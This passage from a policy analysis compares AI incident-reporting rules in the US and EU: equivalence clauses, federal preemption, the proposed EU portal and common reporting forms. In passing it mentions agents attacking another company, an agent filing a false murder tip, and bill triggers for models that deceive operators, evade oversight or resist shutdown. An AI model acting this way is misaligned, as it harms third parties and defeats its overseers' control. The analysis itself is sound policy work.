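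To meet the timing condition, the other agency's deadline must be short enough to leave it time to forward the report. In CISA's example, a company has to tell another agency within 36 hours, which leaves that agency 36 hours to forward the report to CISA within CIRCIA's 72-hour limit. If the other deadline were also 72 hours, the agency would have to share the report immediately. CISA also warns that deadlines can start at different moments. A deadline of 24 hours from *confirmation* of an incident can fall later than one of 72 hours from *reasonable belief*, because a company may take weeks to confirm what it already reasonably believes.

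CISA will list any agreement it reaches with another agency on a public website. Each company must check that the agreement covers both the company and the report it wants to skip. It must check again for later updates, because an agreement about initial reports does not automatically cover them. CISA may end an agreement at any time. A company that wrongly relies on one has failed to report, and Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) notes that CISA will be able to issue subpoenas and that the government can go to court.

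Fein and colleagues point out that the proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that met these conditions. At the June meetings, participants asked CISA to align the rule with the SEC's disclosure rules and with HIPAA, the health privacy law. Neither is a natural match, because the SEC's Form 8-K can fall due weeks after an incident and HIPAA can allow up to 60 days. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting its test, and Fein and colleagues think any harmonisation could be limited.

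An agreement with the Department of War could prevent the most duplicate reporting. Infosecurity Magazine counts 72,000 defence contractors that already report to the department, nearly a quarter of the organisations the rule would cover. The contractors' deadline is also 72 hours, so the two agencies would need a system that shared reports immediately.

Even then, the clause can excuse a company only from reporting to CISA, not from reporting to the other agency, and the statute leaves other agencies' powers intact. The clause also covers only reports to federal agencies, so a frontier developer that had already described an intrusion to New York's DFS would still have to tell CISA.

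### The clauses compared

| Clause | Trigger | Clock | Content | Access for the original recipient | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Part of an overall test: equivalent to California's or stricter | Part of the same test | Part of the same test | None guaranteed | Breaking the federal standard violates SB 53 |
| RAISE Act | Same overall test | Part of the same test | Part of the same test | Copies of federal filings | Breaking the federal standard leaves the state duty unmet |
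| AI Act, Article 73(9) and (10) | Rights infringements stay reportable; the other law decides the rest | Set by the other law for the rest | Set by the other law for the rest | Only to reports of rights infringements | Split between the AI Act and the other law |
| DORA and NIS2 | DORA's "major incident" replaces NIS2's trigger | DORA's | DORA's | The financial supervisor passes on details | DORA's |
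| CIRCIA, as proposed | The other law must require reports of incidents CIRCIA covers | The report must reach CISA by CIRCIA's deadline | Functionally equivalent | Guaranteed by an agreement and a sharing mechanism | The other agency's, but CISA can still contact the company |

CIRCIA sets precise conditions for a report's timing and content, while the state laws combine everything into a single judgement. Of the five, only California doesn't guarantee its own officials either a report or a copy of one after a designation. However, SB 53 is unusually firm on enforcement, because the state can still hold a developer that opts into a federal rule accountable for following it.

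### When the contents match and the triggers don't

Suppose that in early 2027 a federal agency makes the October guidance binding. Developers must report every control incident within 72 hours and describe what happened, why it happened and how they have fixed it. The deadline is shorter than SB 53's 15 days, and the report must include much more than SB 53's four items. The rule is also meant to reduce catastrophic risk, so Cal OES designates it, and a large developer opts in.

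In May, thieves copy the developer's newest model and use it to attack a hospital, and a patient is injured. Under SB 53 alone, the developer would have to report this as a critical safety incident once it learned of the injury. The federal rule doesn't require a report, because a control incident requires an agent to do something nobody told it to do, and the stolen model did what the thieves wanted. The developer therefore meets the federal standard without filing a report, and California treats this as compliance. As a result, the developer doesn't have to report the attack under either law, even though each law requires a fuller or broader report than the other in some respect.

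A lawyer for the state could argue that a rule with a narrower trigger was never "stricter" and that Cal OES should not have designated it. But SB 53 doesn't specify whether the office should compare the two laws as a whole or part by part. If it compares them as a whole, a shorter deadline and a fuller report could outweigh the federal rule's failure to cover some events. The phrase "to the extent" might limit the exemption to events that the federal rule covers, but it more naturally refers to how fully the developer has complied.

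The requirement that a federal rule address catastrophic risk prevents some unsuitable designations. CIRCIA has a shorter deadline than SB 53 and requires more information, but its purpose is the security of computer systems in general. It would not cover a model that deceived its developer without causing a cyber incident, so Cal OES should find it hard to designate CIRCIA.

A milder version of the problem already exists in Europe. NIS2 covers incidents that are *capable* of causing severe disruption, while DORA defines a major incident by its high adverse impact. If a faulty update disabled a bank's backup payment system over a weekend but the main system kept running, NIS2 would arguably require a report, but DORA probably would not. Legislators may have accepted this gap because financial supervisors watch banks closely in other ways. Nobody supervises frontier developers as closely,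 so a missing report from one of them would matter more.

### Whether equivalence favours the weakest rule

People who distrust harmonisation have good reason to expect equivalence clauses to lower standards over time. Developers choose whether to opt in, and will usually do so only when the other rule is easier to follow. The word "substantially" lets officials accept a somewhat weaker rule, and a federal agency can weaken that rule further once a state has accepted it.

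Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe New York's 72-hour reporting limit as a marked departure from California's 15 days. If a future federal law also allowed 15 days, Cal OES could easily accept it, but DFS would have to decide whether a deadline five times as long as its own was substantially equivalent. If DFS decided it was, the 72-hour deadline that Governor Hochul singled out would apply only to developers that hadn't opted for the federal one.

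This has not happened yet, because neither state has designated anything. The experience with CIRCIA suggests a different danger, that an agency may set conditions so demanding that no other report qualifies and every company files twice. A drafter has to avoid both outcomes, and can do so largely through careful wording.

The most useful change is to exempt a developer only for incidents it has reported under the other law, instead of exempting the whole company. CISA's draft does this by excusing an organisation that "reports" an incident to the other agency under an agreement. If California did the same, the developer whose stolen model injured a patient would still have to tell Cal OES, because it had filed nothing with the federal agency. Developers would have to check each event against both triggers, so the clause would save them some paperwork but little legal analysis. That analysis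 seems justified, since a mistake about the trigger can leave an incident entirely unreported.

Other safeguards have fewer drawbacks. A clause can require the other law to be at least as strict on which incidents must be reported, how soon, and what the report must contain, with each judged separately so that a short deadline cannot make up for a missing category of incident. It can require a copy of each federal filing, as New York does, and give that copy the same confidentiality as an ordinary state report. Where the other law covers most events but not all, the clause can still require reports of the rest, as Article 73 does for fundamental rights.

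SB 53 lets a developer declare that it intends to use a federal rule but doesn't require it to do so before an incident. A company could therefore wait to see what went wrong and then pick whichever law required less. To prevent this, the declaration should apply only to incidents that the developer discovers after making it. SB 53 also requires Cal OES to revoke a designation that no longer meets the tests, but the office has to notice that the federal rule has changed. A designation could instead lapse 90 days after any amendment unless Cal OES renewed it, which would give developers time to prepare and officials a reason to review the amended rule.

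A New York report would already meet these tests in California, because the two states' triggers and required contents match and New York's deadline will normally come first. Cal OES could accept a copy of the report filed with DFS without losing anything, but California's legislature would first have to extend SB 53's clause to other states' laws.

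## One national rule in place of several

An equivalence clause leaves a state's reporting duty in force, whereas preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, removes it. Preemption reduces duplicate reporting more, since one Act of Congress could replace the four nearly identical reports that go to offices in California, New York and Illinois. But if the federal rule were narrow, late or poorly enforced, no state rule would remain to cover the incidents it missed.

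Congress has tried a cruder version, which would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who argued that the moratorium would help the heads of large technology companies and not the families who had asked Congress to act. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), and Republican leaders later kept a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. In July 2026 Trahan co-sponsored a bill that would preempt a narrower set of state laws and impose federal duties in their place.

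### The two bills

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in June 2026, would create a federal duty without removing any state one. Under the text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer must report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of these has occurred:

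- a model behaves as if it is trying to deceive its operators, evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- someone steals model weights, or makes an attempt that had a credible prospect of success;
- a model shows capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- a model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, with possibly serious effects on national security or public safety;
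- a near miss.

The Secretary would decide by regulation which models and developers the Act covers, and could base that decision on a model's capabilities instead of computing power. The reporting duty would extend beyond actual incidents, so a developer that found in testing that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon would have to tell Commerce. If a report revealed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

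The near-miss clause is narrow, covering serious harm that was reasonably likely and was prevented only by luck or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards. It would apply if a model gave a student working instructions for a weapon and nobody was hurt because the student had no wish to use them, but not if the developer's filter had blocked the answer. Excluding such blocked attempts would spare officials thousands of reports about safeguards that worked, though they would learn less about which safeguards work best.

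The bill protects reports much as CIRCIA does. Nobody may use a report in court against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government may use the information to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the Act itself. Officials can still act on evidence they obtain independently. The developer whose manager postponed repairing a monitoring tool could therefore tell Commerce about the engineer's January email with less fear. But it would still owe Cal OES a report on the same incident, and SB 53 has no such protection. A cautious lawyer might leave the email out of both reports to keep them consistent.

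The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, follows the state laws more closely. It uses the same computing threshold and four similar kinds of critical safety incident, but it drops the condition that someone must die or be injured before a theft of weights or a loss of control becomes reportable. It also makes every frontier developer liable to penalties, including the low-revenue start-ups that the state laws exempt from them.

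A report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, although Commerce can require more by regulation. After an incident, Commerce could also order an independent assessment of a very large developer, defined as one with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. This would partly meet GovAI's recommendation for independent investigations. The bill provides for incident reports to be kept confidential, but it expressly exempts only the independent assessments from public records requests.

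| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Clock | Seven days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner for imminent or ongoing danger | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from discovery if there is imminent danger to life or limb |
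| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; a law enforcement agency for the 24-hour report |
| Use of the report against the developer | Barred, except to enforce the Act | No restriction |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation, each day counting separately | $1 million per violation, each day counting separately |
| State AI reporting duties | Remain | Preempted |

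Neither bill is law, and neither is known to have passed the House. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor of his bill, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act has six sponsors from both parties and went to the same committee and the Science Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the floor in December. It is unclear whether the hearing took place. A new Democratic majority takes over the House in January, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

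### The duties both bills leave alone

Neither bill coordinates its reports with those already required under cyberattack, securities or data-breach laws. Moran's bill directs Commerce to minimise unnecessary duplication when it writes the rules, but it doesn't name any other reporting law or let a report under one law satisfy another. The FRONTIER Act preempts only state law, and it preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers, such as breach-notification laws. The developer whose chatbot logs leaked in the earlier example would still have to make all 14 filings, including the 11 duplicate notices to attorneys general.

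The FRONTIER Act could create a new duplicate report. In the example of the stolen weights, the developer would have to tell Commerce by Friday 7 May 2027. If CIRCIA's final rule covered the developer by then, the developer would also have to report the theft to CISA by the same day. CIRCIA's equivalence clause would probably not excuse the second report, because the three items in the FRONTIER Act cover much less than CISA wants to know. The EU's AI Office would still expect its own report two days later, because Congress cannot preempt European law.

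A third bill, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would deal with less urgent problems through a voluntary NIST programme to collect reports of AI vulnerabilities and failures, with common definitions and a national database. NIST would have to consult CISA, so the programme might fit better with existing cybersecurity reporting.

### The White House demand

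President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, without waiting for Congress. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its other leaders as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal personnel office.

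Six days later, after Anthropic had disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the Force told AI companies to immediately report incidents involving out-of-control agents to federal authorities. The date comes from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. A Polish account, RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, adds that the Force called notification and repair a critical national security duty and warned that it would not tolerate delays. It also expected companies to cooperate with federal and state police.

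This demand lacks most of the parts of a reporting duty. It applies to every company developing AI and requires immediate notice, but it does not appear to specify in detail which incidents must be reported, list what a report must contain or limit how officials may use it. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the demand also came without sanctions or a way to monitor compliance.

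The demand's legal basis is doubtful. Accounts of the statement mention no statute, and in September CNA had found no general federal duty of this kind. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but the government normally needs authority from Congress to impose an enforceable duty on private companies. A week after the demand, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that its statement had not already made reporting mandatory.

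Companies may comply anyway. The FTC can pursue companies for deceptive practices if they conceal known security weaknesses while claiming their products are safe, and its chairman helps lead the Force. Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, said companies should notify the government of problems and officials should be able to check their claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A developer that cooperates gets no safe harbour in return, and it must still report to Cal OES where SB 53 applies, because a White House statement cannot override a state law.

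The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton said the reporting process should be timely and comprehensive and help companies and agencies coordinate their responses. It is unclear whether Michael or another of the Force's leaders is responsible for designing the process.

### The case for a single rule

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say that a uniform standard would protect the public, give developers clear rules and prevent a patchwork of state regulation (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). For incident reporting, this argument assumes that the state duties are a real burden, that federal officials can make better use of reports, and that one federal duty would replace the state ones without losing anything important.

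The burden of complying with separate state rules is small so far. Only three states have incident-reporting duties for AI developers, and their definitions are nearly the same. At the European Commission's rate of about 12 hours per report, four reports would take about 48 hours of staff time. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, warns of a "fifty-state patchwork". His warning is more convincing as a forecast, because New York and California may both add requirements and other states may write laws that don't match.

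The assumption about federal officials is stronger. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, Cal OES can't trace the spies, and it may not have the classified information it needs to warn other developers. Commerce could pass the report to agencies that do this work. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, makes a similar argument, that the United States has no formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong. But this only supports adding a federal report, and Moran's bill would do that while leaving the state duties in place.

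Two better arguments for preemption are that extra copies of a report on stolen weights are a security risk, and that an unprotected state report can undo the protection federal law gives to the same facts. Congress could solve both problems while keeping state reporting duties in place, by requiring states to accept a copy of the federal report on secure terms and with the same limits on its use. A developer would then file only once.

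### When preemption covers more than the federal duty

The FRONTIER Act, as currently drafted, would require reports of several events that the state laws do not cover. This counts against the worry, among people who distrust preemption, that Congress will replace state duties with a weaker one.

| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act, for a designated model |
|---|---|---|---|
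| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Probably, as a loss of control | Probably |
| A thief copies model weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder nearly reaches the weights | No | No | Yes, if the attempt had a credible prospect of success |
| An agent submits real visa forms by mistake | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A safety filter fails and luck alone prevents a disaster | No | No | Yes |

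The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, but this is uncertain because the bill, like the state laws, doesn't define loss of control. OpenAI could argue that it never lost the ability to shut its agents down. Under Moran's bill, it might argue that the attack is excluded because the agents were taking a test designed to provoke hacking, though that exclusion is unlikely to cover a real attack on another company.

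The preemption clause is the greater danger because it covers far more than the federal duty. It would stop states from requiring any AI developer to report safety or security incidents involving an AI model, whereas the federal duty binds only frontier developers. The preempted incidents also include the "material failure of a safety mitigation", which is not a critical safety incident under the bill. Suppose a small company trains a specialised biology model below the computing threshold and thieves copy it. The company would have no federal duty to report the theft, and states could not enforce laws requiring AI developers to report such thefts.

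This mismatch could grow because Commerce may raise the computing threshold by regulation but may not lower it. Raising it would shrink the group of companies that must report, while the area closed to state regulation stayed the same. The clause would probably also block much of what Governor Newsom has proposed on incident reporting. States could not follow Matias and Zhang's advice to extend reporting to developers of smaller models that power agents, though they could still regulate businesses that only use those models.

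Supporters can reply that the mismatch is deliberate, because states might soon recreate the patchwork of state rules if they could regulate everything Congress left out. Representative Scott Franklin, another co-sponsor, says smaller companies should spend their time on new technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape". Exempting those companies is reasonable if Congress has concluded that small models don't need reporting, but it's a poor reason to block state duties for kinds of incident that nobody has yet considered. A narrower clause could preempt a state duty only where federal law requires the same company to report the same event. Developers would then file one report for events covered by both federal and state law, but would still have to check state law for the rest.

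### If the federal duty fails or arrives late

A court could strike down part of the FRONTIER Act after the Act has preempted state laws. For example, a developer might challenge the duty to publish its safety framework as compelled speech. The bill has no provision for what happens to preemption if such a challenge succeeds. Courts generally try to save the rest of a statute when they strike down one part, so the ban on state duties might survive without the federal duty that justified it.

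An ordinary severability clause, which tells courts to keep the remaining provisions, could make this outcome more likely. The bill instead needs a sentence that ends preemption for any subject on which the federal duty is no longer in force. Supporters can fairly reply that incident reporting is less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than public disclosure, because the reports go confidentially to the government. A court might also conclude that Congress never meant to leave the subject unregulated. If the sponsors are right, the extra sentence would still do them no harm.

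The national rule is more likely to be delayed than defeated in court. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to set up a reporting mechanism, and developers must file their 72-hour reports through it. But the preemption clause has no starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. For up to six months, or longer if Commerce missed its deadline, the only reporting duty on frontier developers under these AI laws would be to alert law enforcement to imminent danger within 24 hours.

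CIRCIA's long rulemaking is a discouraging precedent. Commerce has an easier job because it only needs to set up a secure channel, not write a long rule about who must report. Even so, Congress could remove the risk of a gap in reporting by keeping the state duties in force until the federal channel opens.

Weak enforcement is a third risk, and the bill partly addresses it. State attorneys general can opt in to receive the federal reports and can sue developers that break the federal rules. This keeps the main benefit of redundancy without requiring a second filing. However, the opt-in depends on regulations that the bill allows Commerce to write but does not require, so an unenthusiastic Under Secretary could delay the attorneys general's access. Only attorneys general can opt in, and Cal OES and DFS would lose their guaranteed reports. A clause giving all three states' existing offices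 automatic access to the federal reports would be safer.

### States as early testers

States can also try out rules before Congress adopts them nationally. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, and IAPP found that draft remarkably similar in scope to the three state laws. It also built on Illinois's requirement for independent audits. Illinois and New York had already chosen the 72-hour deadline that the FRONTIER Act uses. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had far fewer state rules to draw on.

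The Hugging Face attack happened within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, and the injury condition in California's definition excluded it. A federal law with the same condition would have excluded it nationwide.

The three states are running only a limited experiment. They can compare deadlines and recipients but not definitions of a critical safety incident, because all three use the same one. With only about five frontier laboratories, each state may also receive too few reports to learn much. A federal office that collected every report might learn faster. It could also use regulation to change what the reports must contain, whereas Cal OES would have to wait for the legislature.

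That is an argument for a federal office, but hardly for preempting the states permanently. New York's and Illinois's duties have not yet begun, so preemption now would end their part of the experiment before it produced any evidence. The June draft limited preemption to three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes, and Saxena explains that Congress could have renewed it. The FRONTIER Act has no time limit. Developers would dislike the uncertainty of an expiry date, but three years is long enough for Commerce to produce at least two of the annual incident reports the bill requires. Congress could then use what companies had reported to decide whether to renew preemption.

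## One portal and one form

Equivalence clauses and preemption reduce the number of reports a company owes. A shared portal or a standard form makes the reports easier to send but leaves every duty in place. In October 2026 the EU's national governments rejected a European Commission plan for a single EU-wide reporting portal, even though a portal seems like the least controversial remedy.

### What laws can share

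Two reporting laws can share a channel (how a report reaches officials), a form (the questions the report answers), a deadline or a trigger (the event that requires a report). Legislators can align any of these without changing the others.

| Shared element | Work it saves the company | Work that remains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Filing on several websites | Everything up to the point of filing | The Commission's proposed portal |
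| Form | Describing the same facts in several formats | Deciding which laws apply and when each report is due | FIRE, a format for financial firms |
| Clock | Tracking several deadlines | Deciding whether the event qualifies under each law | The 24-hour rule for imminent danger in three US states |
| Trigger | Analysing the event separately under each law | Filing with each office by its own deadline | "Critical safety incident" in the same three states |

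California, New York and Illinois have the same reporting trigger and require much the same contents, but reports go to different offices and, outside emergencies, have different deadlines. A developer subject to all three laws analyses an event once but files four reports, because Illinois requires notice to two agencies. With the Commission's portal, by contrast, a company could file in one place but would have to analyse the event under each European law. The analysis probably takes longer than the filing, so the states have standardised the more useful part, even if their common trigger is too narrow.

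A shared portal or form cannot close a gap in what the law requires developers to report. If California had run a joint portal with the EU in July 2026, Cal OES would still have concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the Commission's portal would work

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would add an Article 23a to NIS2. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would have to build and run a "single-entry point" for incident reports. Reporting would work roughly like this:

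1. The company identifies itself, for example with a European Business Wallet, a digital identity for businesses that the Commission proposed at the same time.
2. It submits a notification, which it can use to meet its duties under any of the laws connected to the portal.
3. The portal passes the notification to the authorities entitled to it under each law. ENISA cannot read it unless one of those laws gives it access.
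4. The company can retrieve the notification later and add to it, which suits laws such as NIS2 that require reports in stages.

Five laws would make the portal compulsory: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the eIDAS Regulation (on electronic identification and trust services) and the CER Directive (on the resilience of critical services). The Commission plans to connect reporting rules for electricity grids and aviation by amending secondary legislation. The portal would also accept NIS2's voluntary reports of near misses. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the NIS2 thresholds, deadlines and addressees would stay the same.

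ENISA could build the portal on the platform for reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. The proposal also has an equivalence clause, under which a manufacturer's report of a severe incident under that Act would count under NIS2 too if it contains the information NIS2 requires. For a developer that sells an installed coding assistant and also runs a cloud service, this clause could help more than the portal, because the portal only changes where reports are sent, while the clause removes the need for a second one. However, a NIS2 report would not count under the Act, and the clause does not cover reports of exploited vulnerabilities.

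ENISA would have 18 months to test the portal for each law. It could switch the portal on only after the Commission had checked that it was reliable and confidential and had published a notice confirming this. If the portal failed that check, the duty to use it would start after 24 months instead of 18. The proposal sets no later date, so read literally, it would oblige companies to use the portal at 24 months even if it was still failing and ENISA could not yet open it. The GDPR amendment avoids this problem by requiring companies to keep notifying their data protection authority directly until the portal exists. The articles amending the other four laws need the same provision.

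### The new GDPR deadline

The Commission says the portal leaves the underlying duties unchanged, but another part of the same proposal would give the GDPR a 96-hour deadline and a higher threshold for reporting data breaches. The new threshold would be a likely high risk to people, which is already the threshold for telling those affected, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. The European Data Protection Board would draft a common reporting template and a list of circumstances that indicate high risk, for the Commission to adopt.

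The longer deadline would make European law slightly less uniform, because NIS2 and the GDPR now both allow 72 hours from becoming aware of an incident. Suppose an AI developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and also runs a cloud service in Ireland that NIS2 covers. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, it confirms that an intruder has disrupted the service, copied sensitive data about European customers and taken the weights of its newest model.

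| Report | Due under the proposal | Through the portal? |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Yes |
| NIS2 notification | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Yes |
| GDPR notification | Friday, 9 a.m. (now Thursday, 9 a.m.) | Yes |
| Report to the AI Office under the Code | Saturday, 9 a.m. | No |
| NIS2 final report | One month after the NIS2 notification | Yes |

The developer could file four times instead of five by sending the NIS2 and GDPR notifications together on Thursday, but it would then give up the extra day that the GDPR amendment allows. The early warning contains too few facts to double as a GDPR notification. Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting* asks whether the portal would really let companies "report once, share many", as the Commission promises.

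### Whether the portal covers AI Act reports

*Regulatory Simplification*, a commentary by the telecoms company Telefónica, says the proposal does not yet include AI incident reporting. The text supports this, because Article 23a applies to reports under any EU law that provides for using the portal, and the proposal adds such a provision to each of the five laws but not to the AI Act. It leaves changes to the AI Act to the separate AI omnibus, which is not known to have linked the Act to the portal. As things stand, reports under Articles 55 and 73 of the AI Act would go through other channels.

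Legislators could connect the AI Act to the portal by adding one sentence to each of those articles. The AI Office, which receives Article 55 reports, is part of the Commission, and the eIDAS amendment already routes some notifications to the Commission. Companies would save little, since few developers file under Article 55. The authorities might benefit more. In the example above, the Irish cybersecurity team would hear about an intruder in a cloud network, while the AI Office would hear about a stolen model. A shared portal could show both of them that they were dealing with the same attack.

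### Why governments objected

The Commission and ENISA held two technical workshops on the portal. According to the European Commission, more than 150 participants from member states joined the second, in February 2026. But a month later, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden (2026) argued in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* that the portal would complicate national systems that already work.

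They warned that storing sensitive reports from 27 countries in one place would make the EU more vulnerable if security failed. An attacker could learn which hospitals and power companies had unrepaired weaknesses. The portal would hold little worth stealing if it encrypted each report for its recipient, passed it on and deleted its own copy. Companies would still need to retrieve their earlier reports, but the receiving authorities could store these and let companies open them through the portal.

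The EU already accepts a similar risk with the Cyber Resilience Act platform, which collects reports of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. National portals would limit the damage from any one break-in, though some of the 27 portals might be easier to break into.

The six governments also worried that the portal could fail during a large attack, interrupting reporting under five laws just when officials most needed the reports. The law could require a backup channel, such as a telephone line to each national team, and excuse a company that missed a deadline because the portal was down.

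The governments' concern about relationships is harder to address with technology. They say national CSIRTs spent years building the trust they need to help victims, especially smaller firms. Under the proposal, CSIRTs would still receive the reports and have a duty to respond. But a company that fills in a European web form has to wait for a reply, when it might have got advice during a phone call to its CSIRT. The portal could reduce this problem by showing the right CSIRT's emergency number before the first question. The governments also have an interest of their own, since they want member states to keep sole responsibility for reporting processes.

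Finally, they argued that most organisations operate in one or a few member states and would gain little from a European portal. This is a good argument for national portals, which could still help a local company that owes reports to both a CSIRT and a privacy authority. A European portal would mainly help multinationals, including frontier developers. Even they might gain less than expected, because a developer with its main European office in Dublin already notifies only one data protection authority. A developer with no EU office would gain the most. The one that owed 27 notifications after its chat logs leaked, for example, could presumably send them all through the portal in one submission.

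### National portals instead

The six governments proposed a public website, run by ENISA, that would link to national forms and explain when, where and how to report. It would not receive or store reports. Agence Europe reports that more than a dozen member states later supported a similar compromise.

The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), each member state would set up its own entry point for cyber and data incidents, supported by an EU-level information point. The Council also backed the 96-hour deadline and the higher GDPR threshold.

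Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* adds that the Council wants clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. Unless those arrangements let one national portal forward a report to the others, the developer with no EU office would still have to file 27 reports. National portals would also suit AI Act reports less well, because those go to the AI Office, an EU body.

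A national entry point might not be a single system. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Spain supported the draft's existing wording and questioned a tighter definition that would imply a single technical interface. Under a loose definition, a country could perhaps satisfy the law with a web page that links to separate forms. Companies would find the right offices more easily but would still have to report to each one.

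None of this is law as of December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done in October. The AI omnibus, a separate law from the same legislative package, is already in force. If the portal proposal took effect in mid-2027 and kept the Commission's 18-month timetable, companies would start using the new system around the end of 2028.

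The six governments also wanted to align deadlines and templates, and then definitions. Those changes would help companies more than a portal would, but they are harder to make. The compromise text the governments suggested would have postponed them by leaving the underlying laws unchanged.

### A common form for financial incidents

Financial regulators have already designed a common form without agreeing on reporting deadlines or triggers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, published its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* in 2025. FIRE defines 87 items of information, 39 of them optional. They cover who is reporting and to whom, what happened, what harm resulted, what caused the incident, and what the firm learned. A bank can file an initial, an intermediate and a final report. The initial report requires the least,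 so that reporting doesn't distract the people dealing with the incident.

FIRE has a field where the bank states which criterion required it to report to each authority. For one authority this might be a loss of more than $1 million, and for another the loss of customer data. A bank can send one report to several authorities, but only if they are all at the same reporting stage. If one authority requires an initial report within four hours and another within three days, the second may receive its initial report when the first already expects an update. A common form therefore saves less work when the deadlines differ.

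The form also separates an event from its cause. A bank may know that it had a data breach long before it knows that the attacker got in through phishing. This distinction would be useful for AI agents. A developer could immediately report that its agent had entered another company's server, and later establish whether an attacker had instructed it to.

Authorities can adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none. Banks can also agree with their suppliers to use it, so an AI developer might have to complete a FIRE report for a bank even if no regulator has asked for one. The FSB plans to review experience with the format at a workshop in 2027.

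The FSB (2025) says it reduced the number of items after a consultation and made changes to address concerns about confidentiality and legal liability. Sending one report to several authorities can make those concerns worse, because a company may write every answer with the enforcement agency in mind. A portal should therefore let a company send certain answers only to the authorities entitled to them. Article 23a appears to allow this, because it ties each authority's access to the law under which it receives reports.

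### A common form for AI incidents

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) present a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They began with 88 possible items from four sources: a system for classifying AI, the AI Incident Database, a portal for product recalls and the OECD's own monitor of news reports. They kept the 29 that at least three of the sources used or that added essential detail.

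| | FIRE | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Financial firms reporting to authorities | Anyone reporting an AI incident |
| Items | 87, of which 39 are optional | 29, of which 7 are mandatory |
| Main subjects | The firm, the event, its impact and its cause | The event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the model, its data and its task |
| Events without harm | Outside its definition of an incident | Included as "AI hazards" if they could plausibly lead to harm |
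| Deadlines | None | Left to each country |

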